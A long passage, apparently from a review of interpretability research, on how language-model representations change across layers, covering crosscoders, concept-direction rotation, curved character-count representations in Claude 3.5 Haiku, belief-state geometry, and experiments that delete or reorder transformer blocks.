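The details of a crosscoder's loss affect how strongly training favours one feature shared across layers over separate features at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues penalise a feature's strength multiplied by the sum of its decoder lengths. One feature with strength 1 and a decoder length of 1 at each of ten layers has a penalty of 10, the same total as ten separate single-layer features. If the penalty used the length of all the decoder vectors joined together, the shared feature would have a penalty of only $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, which would favour merging. The summed penalty is neutral,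 but merging still helps because a shared feature takes up only one place in a limited dictionary.

A method that favours one kind of feature can still provide evidence if its results could have been different. Multi-layer SAEs favour directions that work at many layers, so it is informative that most of their features were active at just one layer on a given token. Crosscoders let a feature's direction change between layers, so the stability that Lindsey and colleagues found is also informative. The crosscoders' lower loss with the same number of features shows that the layers share structure, because a shared dictionary would not help otherwise.

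Because each layer adds its update to the residual stream, layers share structure even when the updates are random, and a crosscoder could save space by describing each earlier layer's contribution only once. A feature's persistence across layers therefore does not show that later layers use it. A high correspondence score is even weaker evidence when the method trains features to correspond, unless the same procedure gives a low score for unrelated layers. One could test this by pairing each token's vector at one layer with a different token's vector at the next, then retraining from scratch.

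A stronger test would check the links found by one of these methods using SAEs that were not used to find them. Researchers could remove a feature from the stream at one layer, run the next block normally, and use a separately trained SAE to measure whether the predicted successor's activation falls more than that of other features usually active on the same tokens.

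## Features that rotate or curve with depth

A feature's direction in the residual stream can change from layer to layer, and a model can arrange the values of a quantity along a curve. Researchers often treat a feature as a single fixed direction, which fails in both cases. Across 29 models, the direction separating texts with and without a given concept shifts by about 73 degrees over a typical stretch of layers, although later layers may be adding to the old direction instead of turning it. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads build a curved representation of how many characters a line contains, and other heads rotate it to detect when the line is almost full.

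### How a concept's direction changes across layers

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, looked for the layers where a concept such as negation or credibility takes shape. The method starts from pairs of texts, one that expresses the concept and one that does not, and compares the two groups' states at the last token. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the groups' average states at layer $\ell$, and $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are their covariance matrices, the separation at that layer is

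$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{tr}\,\Sigma_+ + \text{tr}\,\Sigma_-\right)}}$$

The separation $S$ is the distance between the groups relative to the spread within them. A concept allocation zone is the stretch of layers between the low points on either side of a peak in $S$. Henry also defines a velocity, the smoothed change in separation from one layer to the next, and a coherence, the share of total variance along the first principal component of the two groups combined. High coherence alone is weak evidence about the concept, because that component may reflect some other difference between the texts.

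Henry applied these measures to seven concepts in 35 models from eight families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. A concept typically had about two zones. The zones cover every layer by design, so a layer is not special because it falls in one. For the concept of causation in GPT-2 XL, a single zone spans all 48 layers. The data confirmed none of the seven predictions Henry had published in advance. For example, concepts did not form in a consistent order across models, and the median rank correlation with the average order was only 0.05.

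The companion study, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), follows the direction from $\mu_-$ to $\mu_+$ through each zone. Across 17 concepts in 29 models (493 combinations), the cosine similarity between the direction at a zone's first layer and at its last averages 0.285. When Henry estimated the direction twice at the same layer, from separate halves of the texts, the two estimates had a cosine similarity of about 0.97, so noise cannot explain most of the change. Henry ran this check at the layers of peak separation, where estimates are most reliable, and estimates at a zone's first layer are probably noisier.

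Henry calls this change a rotation. (It concerns one direction, unlike the rotations of the whole stream that Procrustes analysis measures.) But each layer adds to the stream, so the difference between the group averages at the end of a zone is the difference at its start plus whatever the layers in between have added:

$$\Delta_{\text{exit}} = \Delta_{\text{entry}} + \Delta_{\text{added}}$$

If the added part is perpendicular to the original difference and 3.4 times as long, the cosine similarity between entry and exit is $1/\sqrt{1 + 3.4^2} \approx 0.28$, even though the original difference is still fully present.

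Growth on this scale would not be unusual. In the earlier example, every update is perpendicular to the stream and 30% as long. If the difference between the groups grows in the same way, the cosine similarity falls to $1.09^{-12} \approx 0.36$ over 12 blocks, or 24 updates. Much of the apparent rotation could therefore be accumulation. To distinguish accumulation from replacement, one could project the states at the end of a zone onto the direction from its start. Later layers have added to the old direction if the groups still differ as much along it as they did before, and have replaced it if that difference has gone.

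The direction also keeps turning after a zone ends, but more slowly. Henry compares the direction at a zone's last layer with the direction at the next layer, called the handoff layer. The average cosine similarity is 0.828, or a turn of about 34 degrees. This excludes zones that end at the final layer, which would be compared with itself. The largest single-layer change within a zone has an average cosine similarity of about 0.62, or about 52 degrees. Henry did not measure whether the direction persists to the output.

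#### What a probe from one layer misses

A probe can work well at the layer where a researcher trained it and poorly elsewhere. The directions at a zone's first and last layers have a cosine similarity of 0.285, so the first accounts for only 8% of the squared length of the last. Concepts with several zones also have a different direction at each peak, with average cosine similarities between 0.12 and 0.41.

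To compare layers, Henry removed the concept's direction $u$ from the stream, replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot u)u$, and measured how much separation remained at the final layer. Removal at the handoff layers worked better than removal at the peaks in 341 of the 493 combinations (69%). However, it worked better than removal at other layers of similar depth only 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. The advantage therefore seems to come from intervening later, when fewer layers remain to restore the concept, rather than from anything special about the handoff layer.

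Removing the direction at the handoff layer reduced the final separation by 66% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. Part of the 66% reduction may be automatic, because the measure of separation uses the same difference between averages that the intervention removes.

Intervening in several zones at once did not reliably help. Among concepts with several zones, it worked better than the best single intervention for 13 of 16 in Qwen2.5-7B, but worse for all 26 in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. One possible reason is that an early removal changes the later states, so the directions Henry measured in the intact model no longer fit them.

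### Curved sets of states and their tangents

A feature can look linear in a small range of states and still belong to a curve. Suppose a state has three coordinates,

$$h = (a,\ \cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

where $a$ is the strength of an ordinary feature and $\theta$ represents the day of the week as an angle on a circle. A small increase in $a$ always moves the state along $(1, 0, 0)$. A small increase in $\theta$ moves it along $(0, -\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$, which is $(0, 0, 1)$ at the start of the circle and $(0, -1, 0)$ a quarter of the way round. A direction that tracks the day perfectly near one point is useless at the other. The directions in which small changes can move a state make up the tangent space at that state.

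Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, use tangent spaces to separate the linear parts of a state from the curved parts. They model a state as a sum of both,

$$h = \sum_j a_j c_j + \sum_r p_r$$

where each $c_j$ is the direction of an ordinary feature and each $p_r$ is a point on a curved set. An ordinary feature's contribution, $a_j c_j$, lies within the tangent space, because the feature can become stronger or weaker. A point on a circle is perpendicular to its tangent. In the example, projecting $h$ onto its own tangent space gives $(a, 0, 0)$, and the remainder is $(0, \cos\theta, \sin\theta)$.

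Mackey and colleagues tested the method on a small network with a 16-dimensional stream that had two tasks. It added numbers modulo 53, using circles, and copied a sparse list of eight values, using ordinary directions. When they kept only the tangent part of the state, the network still copied the list, but its addition fell to chance. When they kept only the rest of the state, addition still worked, but copying got much worse.

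This result depends on the circles having a fixed size. If a model can also make a circular feature stronger or weaker, its states have the form $r(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and changing $r$ moves the state along its own direction. The tangent space then contains the whole state vector, so the method would classify the feature as linear. Mackey and colleagues describe the split as a heuristic.

They also applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-2 7B and Llama-3.2 3B, and read out each part with the J-lens. The J-lens refines the logit lens by multiplying a state by the average Jacobian from its layer to the last layer, and then applying the output matrix. In Qwen, the tangent part alone gave better readings than the full state on five of six sets of test questions, and equal readings on the sixth. Arithmetic was the main exception. In OLMo, the remainder gave better readings than the full state, and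 in Llama both parts gave worse readings than the full state. These results suggest that much of the readable content is linear, but the J-lens is itself a linear map, so it may miss information that the model stores along a curve.

### Counting characters to break a line

Much ordinary text, such as emails and source code, has lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to count the characters already in the line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the line breaks with high probability.

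#### The curve that represents the count

After the second layer, linear regression on the residual stream predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than lying along one direction, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. Regression can still predict the count from a single direction, just as height alone identifies each step of a spiral staircase.

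Ten features from a crosscoder cover the curve. Each fires over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlap so that about two features are active at a time. The ranges get wider as the count grows. Together the features describe a single quantity, though a researcher looking at them one by one could take them for ten separate properties.

The curve is a compromise between using few dimensions and representing counts precisely. A separate perpendicular direction for each count would use 150 dimensions. Along a single direction, the model would have to make the vectors for high counts extremely long to keep neighbouring counts apart, and normalisation would undo much of the difference in length. A curve in six dimensions can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable with vectors of similar length, but it introduces some interference. Counts that are far apart have negative cosine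 similarities, and counts even further apart have slightly positive ones again. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated points that attract their neighbours and repel all others in a six-dimensional space.

#### How several heads build it

The count comes mainly from attention heads in the first two layers. A typical head in the first layer attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output therefore reflects roughly how many tokens ago the line began, and a further adjustment accounts for the length of those tokens. Since tokens average about four characters, a head that switches after 8 tokens and looks back over at most 16 would distinguish counts around 32 from counts around 96.

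One such head can produce only a slight curve, because its output moves along a nearly straight segment between two values as its attention shifts from the line break to other tokens. Several heads can bend the path more if their attention shifts at different points. For example, if one head's output moves from 0 to 1 along a first axis over tokens 1 to 8, and another's does the same along a second axis over tokens 9 to 16, their sum moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and then to $(1,1)$. Neither head could produce that corner alone.

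In Haiku, five heads in the first layer are enough to predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97. The outputs of the second-layer heads curve more strongly because their inputs already contain the curve from the first layer.

#### How heads compare the count with the line width

The model represents the width of earlier lines along a similar curve at the line-break tokens. Certain "boundary heads" compare this width with the current line's character count. Their query and key matrices rotate the two curves relative to each other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

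A single circle is enough to show why this works. Place count $i$ at angle $i\delta$ and width $k$ at angle $k\delta$, and let the query matrix rotate the count by an extra $\epsilon\delta$. The attention score is then proportional to

$$\cos\big((k - i - \epsilon)\,\delta\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 5$, the score peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width of the line. With only one dimension, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$. It would be higher at character 40 of an 80-character line (3,200) than at character 45 of a 50-character line (2,250), even though only the second line is about to end.

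A single boundary head cannot distinguish every number of remaining characters. One head, for example, responds almost identically to 5 and 17. Haiku has several such heads in the same layer, each with a different offset, and their summed output traces a two-dimensional curve that distinguishes all the relevant values.

Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Whether the word fits depends on the difference between the two numbers, so a single flat boundary can separate cases where it fits from cases where it doesn't. On real data, a boundary based on the average states ranked a randomly chosen true line break above a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time.

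#### What the interventions test

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the character-count subspace from one early layer, the model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count directly. In a prompt with 42 characters on the current line, they subtracted the average state for the true count and added the average for another:

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

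Making this swap in three early layers, at the last two tokens, changed whether the model predicted a line break. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough. A similar swap worked for the number of remaining characters.

They then used these findings to interfere with the model's line-break predictions. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary prose drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. Strings that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to reduce the probability of a new one more, as the proposed mechanism implies.

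These experiments show that the subspace controls line breaking, but not that its curvature matters, because swapping one average for another would work equally well if the averages lay along a straight line. The evidence for the rotation comes from the weights of the boundary heads and from how their attention changes near the end of a line of text. Mackey and colleagues cite later work in which Hindupur and colleagues (2026) argue that the model's interactions with such curves are mainly linear. This partly depends on how the interactions are described, since a rotation is a linear map.

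### Geometry known in advance

Gurnee and colleagues had to discover the shape of the count. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, instead trained small transformers on artificial data for which theory predicts a shape. The data come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An ideal observer who sees only the tokens can keep track of a belief, the probability of each hidden state. If $\eta$ is the current belief and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving between each pair of states, the new belief after seeing $x$ is

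$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one.

One simple process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states correspond to which of these comes next.

| Tokens seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Probability that the next token is 0 |
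|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The beliefs in the first and last rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the tokens after it. A model that merged them would lose information it needs later.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal in that triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the beliefs and recovered this fractal in the final layer. The fractal emerged gradually during training and remained clear on the 80% of the data they had held out. When they fitted the map to beliefs assigned to the wrong inputs, it sent every input to the middle of the triangle, so the regression had not imposed the shape.

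The result was different for a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. No single layer contained an accurate map of the 36 possible beliefs, but the concatenated states of all the layers did. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

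The layers together can contain information that no single layer contains. Subtracting the state after one block from the state after the next gives what the second block added, so a regression on both states can use each block's contribution separately, including anything that a later block has cancelled or obscured. No later layer at the same position can do this, because it receives only the current sum. But attention layers at later positions can each read the earlier position at their own depth, so the model as a whole still has access to information that a probe of any one layer would miss.

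Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, hand-built by another researcher, that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so linear representation is not the only possible solution. They did not test how their model updates its beliefs, or intervene to see whether it uses the geometry they found.

### Who does the updating: attention or the MLPs?

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) assigns separate roles to attention and MLP layers. The experiments used small transformers trained on tasks where the correct probability of every answer is known. In one task, the model learns a random one-to-one mapping between symbols from example pairs. If there are 20 symbols and the model has seen 12 different pairs, a new input could map to any of the 8 remaining outputs, so the ideal prediction has an entropy of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. A model with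 2.67 million parameters came within about 0.003 bits of the ideal entropy on average.

The paper concludes that attention retrieves the relevant information, while MLPs do most of the numerical updating. The main evidence is from linear probes that predict the ideal entropy. Each probe is trained on the stream before a sublayer and tested unchanged on the stream after it. The reported improvements are largest for MLPs.

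This evidence is weaker than it seems. A fixed probe registers only changes along the direction it already reads, so it misses better information that a sublayer writes along a new direction. In the mapping task, the ideal entropy for a new input depends only on how many pairs the model has seen, so a probe could predict it from that count without any information about which outputs remain possible. The explanation of the plotted results also contradicts itself about which sign means an improvement.

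Attention also seems to do more than retrieve. In deeper layers, queries align increasingly with the keys of the options that are still possible, which is part of how the model eliminates the others. In a second task, tracking a hidden Markov model, a version trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits on 20-token sequences, the training length. On 50-token sequences, its error rose to 1.79 bits, compared with 0.03 for the full model. Late attention is therefore essential for longer sequences, but this result does not show whether it is needed for retrieval or for updating.

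The proposed role of the first layer is also uncertain. Removing one of its heads did far more damage than removing any other head. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* attributes this to unusually perpendicular keys, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.052, which it compares with 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But random vectors in that many dimensions should average about 0.058, so the keys are only slightly more perpendicular than chance.

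In Haiku, by contrast, attention heads construct the character count themselves. Which kind of layer does the computing probably depends on the task. Attention averages over earlier tokens, which suits counting, but the multiplication and division in a belief update are harder to perform without an MLP.

### How far these cases extend to ordinary text

Line breaking is the most natural of these tasks because it occurs often in training data. But the detailed account covers only one model, Haiku, on prose that the researchers wrapped themselves, and it does not explain how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the setup with openly available models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

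Other ordered quantities do not always form such clean curves. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar examined bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. Quantities that the model can compute locally from the tokens formed one-dimensional curves with overlapping features. Quantities that require combining information across positions, or extracting meaning, had representations with more dimensions or no coherent shape.

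The belief-state results are even harder to extend to natural language. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and at most three tokens. An exact belief about the hidden causes of natural language would need far more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could store at most a compressed version. Theory does not yet predict what that version should look like.

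Henry's studies cover everyday concepts, but language models wrote the texts, which do not always contrast as intended. For moral valence, only 45% of human raters' individual ratings were valid, and none of the ten pairs they checked met the standard for agreement between raters, mainly because the texts meant to lack the concept expressed its opposite. Concepts like these also have no known scale. Gurnee and colleagues could trace a curve because every token has an exact character count, which they could use to order the states. Nobody can order texts by credibility as precisely, so if a model represents credibility along a curve, an SAE might split the curve into several features that seem unrelated.

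## Skipping, swapping and erasing layers

To find out which updates matter, researchers delete, reorder or replace them and see how the predictions change. An update's length and direction are not enough to tell whether the model uses it. If the two leading tokens in a prediction have logits of 5.0 and 4.9, a short update that raises the second by 0.2 changes the top choice, while a far longer one changes nothing if it lies in directions that no later matrix reads. Researchers have found that a model can usually do without any one of its middle blocks, and that in several large models the second half of the blocks affects little besides the prediction at the current token. These results are hard to interpret because removing a block also disturbs the blocks after it.

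### Deleting and reordering blocks

Researchers delete a block by leaving out its update and passing the stream on unchanged. In 2016, Veit and colleagues found that image networks tolerate such deletions only if they have skip connections. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeated the test on transformers. Only the first block was crucial, and deleting any other block hardly made the predictions worse.

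Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single blocks from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped two neighbouring ones. The models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy, except after changes to the first block, which left them almost unable to predict the next token. Swapping the last two blocks did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. In the middle of the network, swapping two blocks did less harm than deleting one.

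The update equations suggest why. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the updates that two neighbouring blocks would produce from the same stream $h$, and let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the Jacobians of those updates. If the updates are small, the stream after both blocks is approximately

$$h + u_1 + u_2 + J_2 u_1$$

Swapping the blocks replaces the last term with $J_1 u_2$, so it changes only how one block responds to the other. Deleting the first block removes both $u_1$ and the second block's response to it. If a swap is harmless, the two blocks therefore interact weakly, but their updates may still be essential.

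In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) changed many consecutive middle blocks at once, mainly in Llama 2 7B and BERT. They did not retrain Llama 2 afterwards. The table lists the changes from least to most harmful.

| Change to the middle blocks | Effect on average test scores |
|---|---|
| Random order, or the parallel version below run three times | Smallest decline |
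| Reverse order | Somewhat larger decline |
| All blocks run in parallel on the same input, outputs averaged | Larger again |
| All blocks skipped | Larger still |
| Every block replaced by a copy of the central one | Rapid fall to the level of guessing |

In the parallel version, each block outputs the stream plus its own update, so averaging ten outputs shrinks every update to a tenth of its size. Running the parallel blocks repeatedly restores some of the lost size, which may be why the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel blocks.

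Layer order mattered most for mathematics and reasoning. On a problem from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the parallel version set up the right calculations but worked out 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. Some arithmetic steps therefore seem to depend on earlier ones within a single pass through the model.

Sun and colleagues concluded that the middle blocks share one representation space, and that the first few and last few blocks have separate spaces. Their skipping and reordering results support this better than their other evidence, the high cosine similarity between states in the middle of the network. Nearby states in a stream are similar even when the updates are unrelated, as the earlier example showed.

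Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out how far this effect goes. They measure the similarity $s_{\ell m}$ between the states after blocks $\ell$ and $m$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and combine all the pairs in a model of $L$ blocks into one score:

$$D = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{\ell, m} s_{\ell m}}$$

The score is $L$ if all the states are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. If every block adds an update of the same size that is unrelated to the others, the similarity between states $\ell$ and $m$ is $\ell/m$ for $\ell \le m$, and the score is $2L/(L+1)$. A model with 32 such blocks would score only 1.94 even though no two blocks do the same thing, so a score near 2 doesn't show that a model wastes its depth. Fifteen of the sixteen models tested scored below $2L/(L+1)$, largely because their updates are correlated.

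### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined their deletion results with other measurements to propose four stages of inference:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Sensitivity to deletion; attention mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress |
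| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common after mid-depth |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that no longer help | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

They call this a hypothesis and warn that the stages overlap and that individual tokens may follow other paths. The deletions support only part of the hypothesis. They show that the ends of the network are more sensitive than the middle, but the evidence for the boundary between the second and third stages comes from neuron counts and the logit lens.

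Some other signs are ambiguous too. Attention to the five preceding tokens falls with depth, which could mean that later heads attend to more distant tokens or that they spread their attention more widely. Lad and colleagues also found that attention updates are longer than MLP updates in the first few blocks, but Lombardo and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen2.5.

### Updates and the stream in Llama 3.1 70B

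*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examines whether deep models build complex results out of simpler ones or spread the same work over more blocks, mainly in the 80-block Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the main results come from only 10 random GSM8K problems, although the paper reports similar patterns in other Llama models and several Qwen models.

They first divided the length of each update by the length of the stream it joins. This ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rises again in the last few blocks. Some decline is expected, since the stream grows and an update of the same length changes the direction of a longer stream less. A model could compensate with larger weights in later blocks, but most training uses weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

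Next, they measured the cosine similarity between each update and the stream. They interpreted a value near zero as the update writing a new feature, a negative value as erasing existing features and a positive value as strengthening them. The cosine is near zero in the first block and mostly positive in the next few. It is then mostly negative until about mid-depth, where it turns positive just as the updates become relatively short. On this interpretation, much of the first half of the network erases information and the second half strengthens what remains.

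#### Does a negative cosine mean erasure?

A cosine summarises an update in one number, so it can hide most of what the update does. Suppose the stream contains one feature with strength 10, and an update removes 3 units of it and writes a new, perpendicular feature with strength 4. The update's cosine with the stream is −0.6, which looks like erasure, but the new feature makes up 64% of the update's squared length. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not detect new features written alongside an erasure.

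Conversely, an update can count as writing something new when it only changes the balance between old features. If the stream contains two equally strong features, an update that weakens one and strengthens the other by the same amount has a cosine of zero with the stream.

Csordás and colleagues also mention superposition. If a new feature's direction has a cosine of −0.1 with the strongest feature in the stream, writing the new feature gives the block's output a slightly negative cosine with the stream, even if the block is not responding to the old feature. Such overlaps should partly cancel out when many features are present, so they do not easily explain why the cosine has the same sign across dozens of consecutive blocks.

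Constant vectors are a simpler explanation for that. Suppose half of the stream's squared length, and a tenth of an update's, lies along a direction shared by all tokens. If the rest is unrelated, their cosine is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.22$, or −0.22 if the shared parts point in opposite directions. Neither value would reflect features of the text. Subtracting the averages before computing the cosine would remove this effect.

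A positive cosine between a block's update and the stream is also weak evidence of "strengthening", because it does not show which features grow relative to the others. An update that points exactly along the stream scales every feature by the same factor, and the next normalisation cancels that scaling. The cosine's change of sign at mid-depth has been observed repeatedly, but establishing erasure would require showing that particular features are weaker after a block than before it.

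### Which later computations depend on a block

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one block at a time and measured how much the updates of later blocks changed. If $u_\ell$ is a later block's normal update and $\bar u_\ell$ its update after the skip, the relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert u_\ell - \bar u_\ell \rVert}{\lVert u_\ell \rVert}$$

They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts because a model might need some late blocks only rarely. However, a single unusual token can then determine the result.

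Skipping a block in the first half strongly changed later updates, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but damaged the output about as much. The late blocks therefore matter to the output, but they seem to work largely independently of one another. This apparent independence follows partly from their short updates, since removing an update only 3% as long as the stream turns the next block's input by less than 2 degrees.

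In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped the block only up to a chosen token and measured only the tokens after it. Blocks in the second half now had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. Logit lens predictions begin to approach the final prediction at about the same depth. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token and does not compute results that later tokens reuse.

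The architecture guarantees some decline in this test. A block can affect later tokens only through attention in the blocks above it. Block 40 of 80 has 40 attention layers above it, block 70 has 10, and the last block has none. This would produce a gradual decline, but the observed drop is concentrated near the middle.

#### Erasing one token's state

Csordás and colleagues tested how deep into the network the information at a token still matters by replacing that token's state after a given block with an average state, leaving all other tokens alone. If the network calculates step by step across its layers, the numbers used in later steps should matter until deeper layers. In an arithmetic example, all the tokens mattered about equally until mid-depth and very little afterwards. A question that required two linked facts gave a less clear result, but replacing states in the second half of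 the network again had little effect.

This experiment shows when other tokens stop reading from the erased one. The calculation may continue after that, because the last token's later blocks could still combine the numbers it has collected.

Csordás and colleagues also summarised the effects on later tokens as a depth score, the average block number weighted by each block's importance. If blocks 1, 2 and 3 had importances of 3, 2 and 1, the score would be 1.67. In tests with 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts linked in a question.

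There were exceptions. In Qwen3 32B, the blocks before about block 40 hardly built on one another's results from earlier tokens, but after that point all the earlier work seemed to matter. Small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, especially when training did not require them to predict the questions. The transformer design therefore does not force a model to use a fixed depth.

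#### Mapping a shallow model onto a deep one

If a deeper model performs new kinds of computation, a shallower model's states should not predict all of its states. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 blocks, and Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. They trained a linear map from each layer of the small model to each layer of the large one and measured the error relative to the length of the true state. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. They take this as evidence that the larger model spreads the same computation over more blocks.

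The result comes from one pair of models, and the error measure gives more weight to the directions that contribute most to a state's length. So the larger model could compute something new along a few weak directions without changing the error much.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support. In Pythia models, the angle by which a middle block turns the stream is roughly inversely proportional to the number of blocks, so a middle block in a model twice as deep turns the stream about half as much. The paper also estimates, from about 200 published training results, that the part of the loss that depends on depth is roughly inversely proportional to depth.

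One hypothesis is that many middle blocks make similar but imperfect corrections, whose errors partly cancel. This would explain why deleting one block does little harm. It would also mean that a deep model can need all of its blocks for accuracy even though it can do without any single one.

### Does the depth used depend on the difficulty?

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated many of these measurements on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They found no consistent increase in effective depth for harder tasks, or in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. But their estimates depend heavily on the measure. On a test of everyday reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model changes from computing to refining at 64% of its depth judged by the cosine's change of sign, but at 96% judged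 by the overlap between the logit lens's top five tokens and the final ones. When estimates differ this much, a modest effect of difficulty would be easy to miss.

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, April 2026) used a more controlled task. Each prompt is a short story about a family that ends with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model has to supply the relationship. The number of links between the two people, from 2 to 10, sets the difficulty. Every answer is a single token, so the model has to find it in one forward pass.

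They used the logit lens to see when the answer appears, and patching to see when information moves between tokens. To patch, they changed one relationship in the story, then put a single token's original state back at a chosen layer. The recovery score measures how far this restores the original answer. If the original answer leads the new one by 3 logits in the original story, trails it by 1 in the changed story and leads by 2 after the patch, the recovery is $(2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 75\%$.

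They tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. They also finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models, either by changing every weight (full finetuning) or by using LoRA to add a small trainable correction to the attention matrices only.

| | Pretrained | LoRA | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer appear later for longer chains? | In some larger models | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
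| Do more layers move information between tokens for longer chains? | Generally | Yes | Yes, and the most layers overall |
| Does the model remain a good general language model? | Not applicable | Mostly, but not the smaller Pythia models | No |

The evidence from pretrained models is limited, as Curth and colleagues acknowledge. In models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several blocks earlier for short chains than for long ones. But accuracy on long chains also stayed lower, and the start of a smaller rise is harder to detect. In the patching tests, the changed relationship spread to other tokens earlier for longer stories than for shorter ones. On average it also reached the final token earlier, but this second pattern disappeared when the stories contained more varied relationships.

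Finetuning gave clearer results. The fully finetuned models used more of their depth on harder stories but did worse on chains of 11 to 15 links, which were longer than any in training. The LoRA models handled those chains well. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses its full depth on the training examples has no layers left to use for longer ones. They also suggest that having to remain a general language model limits how many layers a pretrained model can devote to reasoning.

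These findings weaken the claim that depth never adapts to difficulty, but they are easier to reconcile with the claim that late blocks refine the current prediction. Curth and colleagues found the same shrinking updates and increasingly positive cosines in most of the pretrained models, with Phi-1 the main exception for the cosines. However, while the models could name a family relationship from about two-thirds of the way through, the last blocks lowered the probability of such words and made the predictions more spread out. This may correct overconfidence, which would still refine the prediction.

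### Unfamiliar states

When a block is skipped, the next block receives a state unlike those it received in training. It may then malfunction, and the drop in performance would not measure the value of what the skipped block computed. Repeating the central block in Llama 2 is an extreme case. Sun and colleagues found that the repetition pushed the states apart and greatly increased their variance in the last two layers. The collapse in performance shows that the middle blocks are not interchangeable, but some of it probably comes from these abnormal states.

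Even a replacement made entirely of natural values can create an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example. If natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, then $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural. Replacing the second coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with that of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc. They found that three common intervention methods produce such unnatural states.

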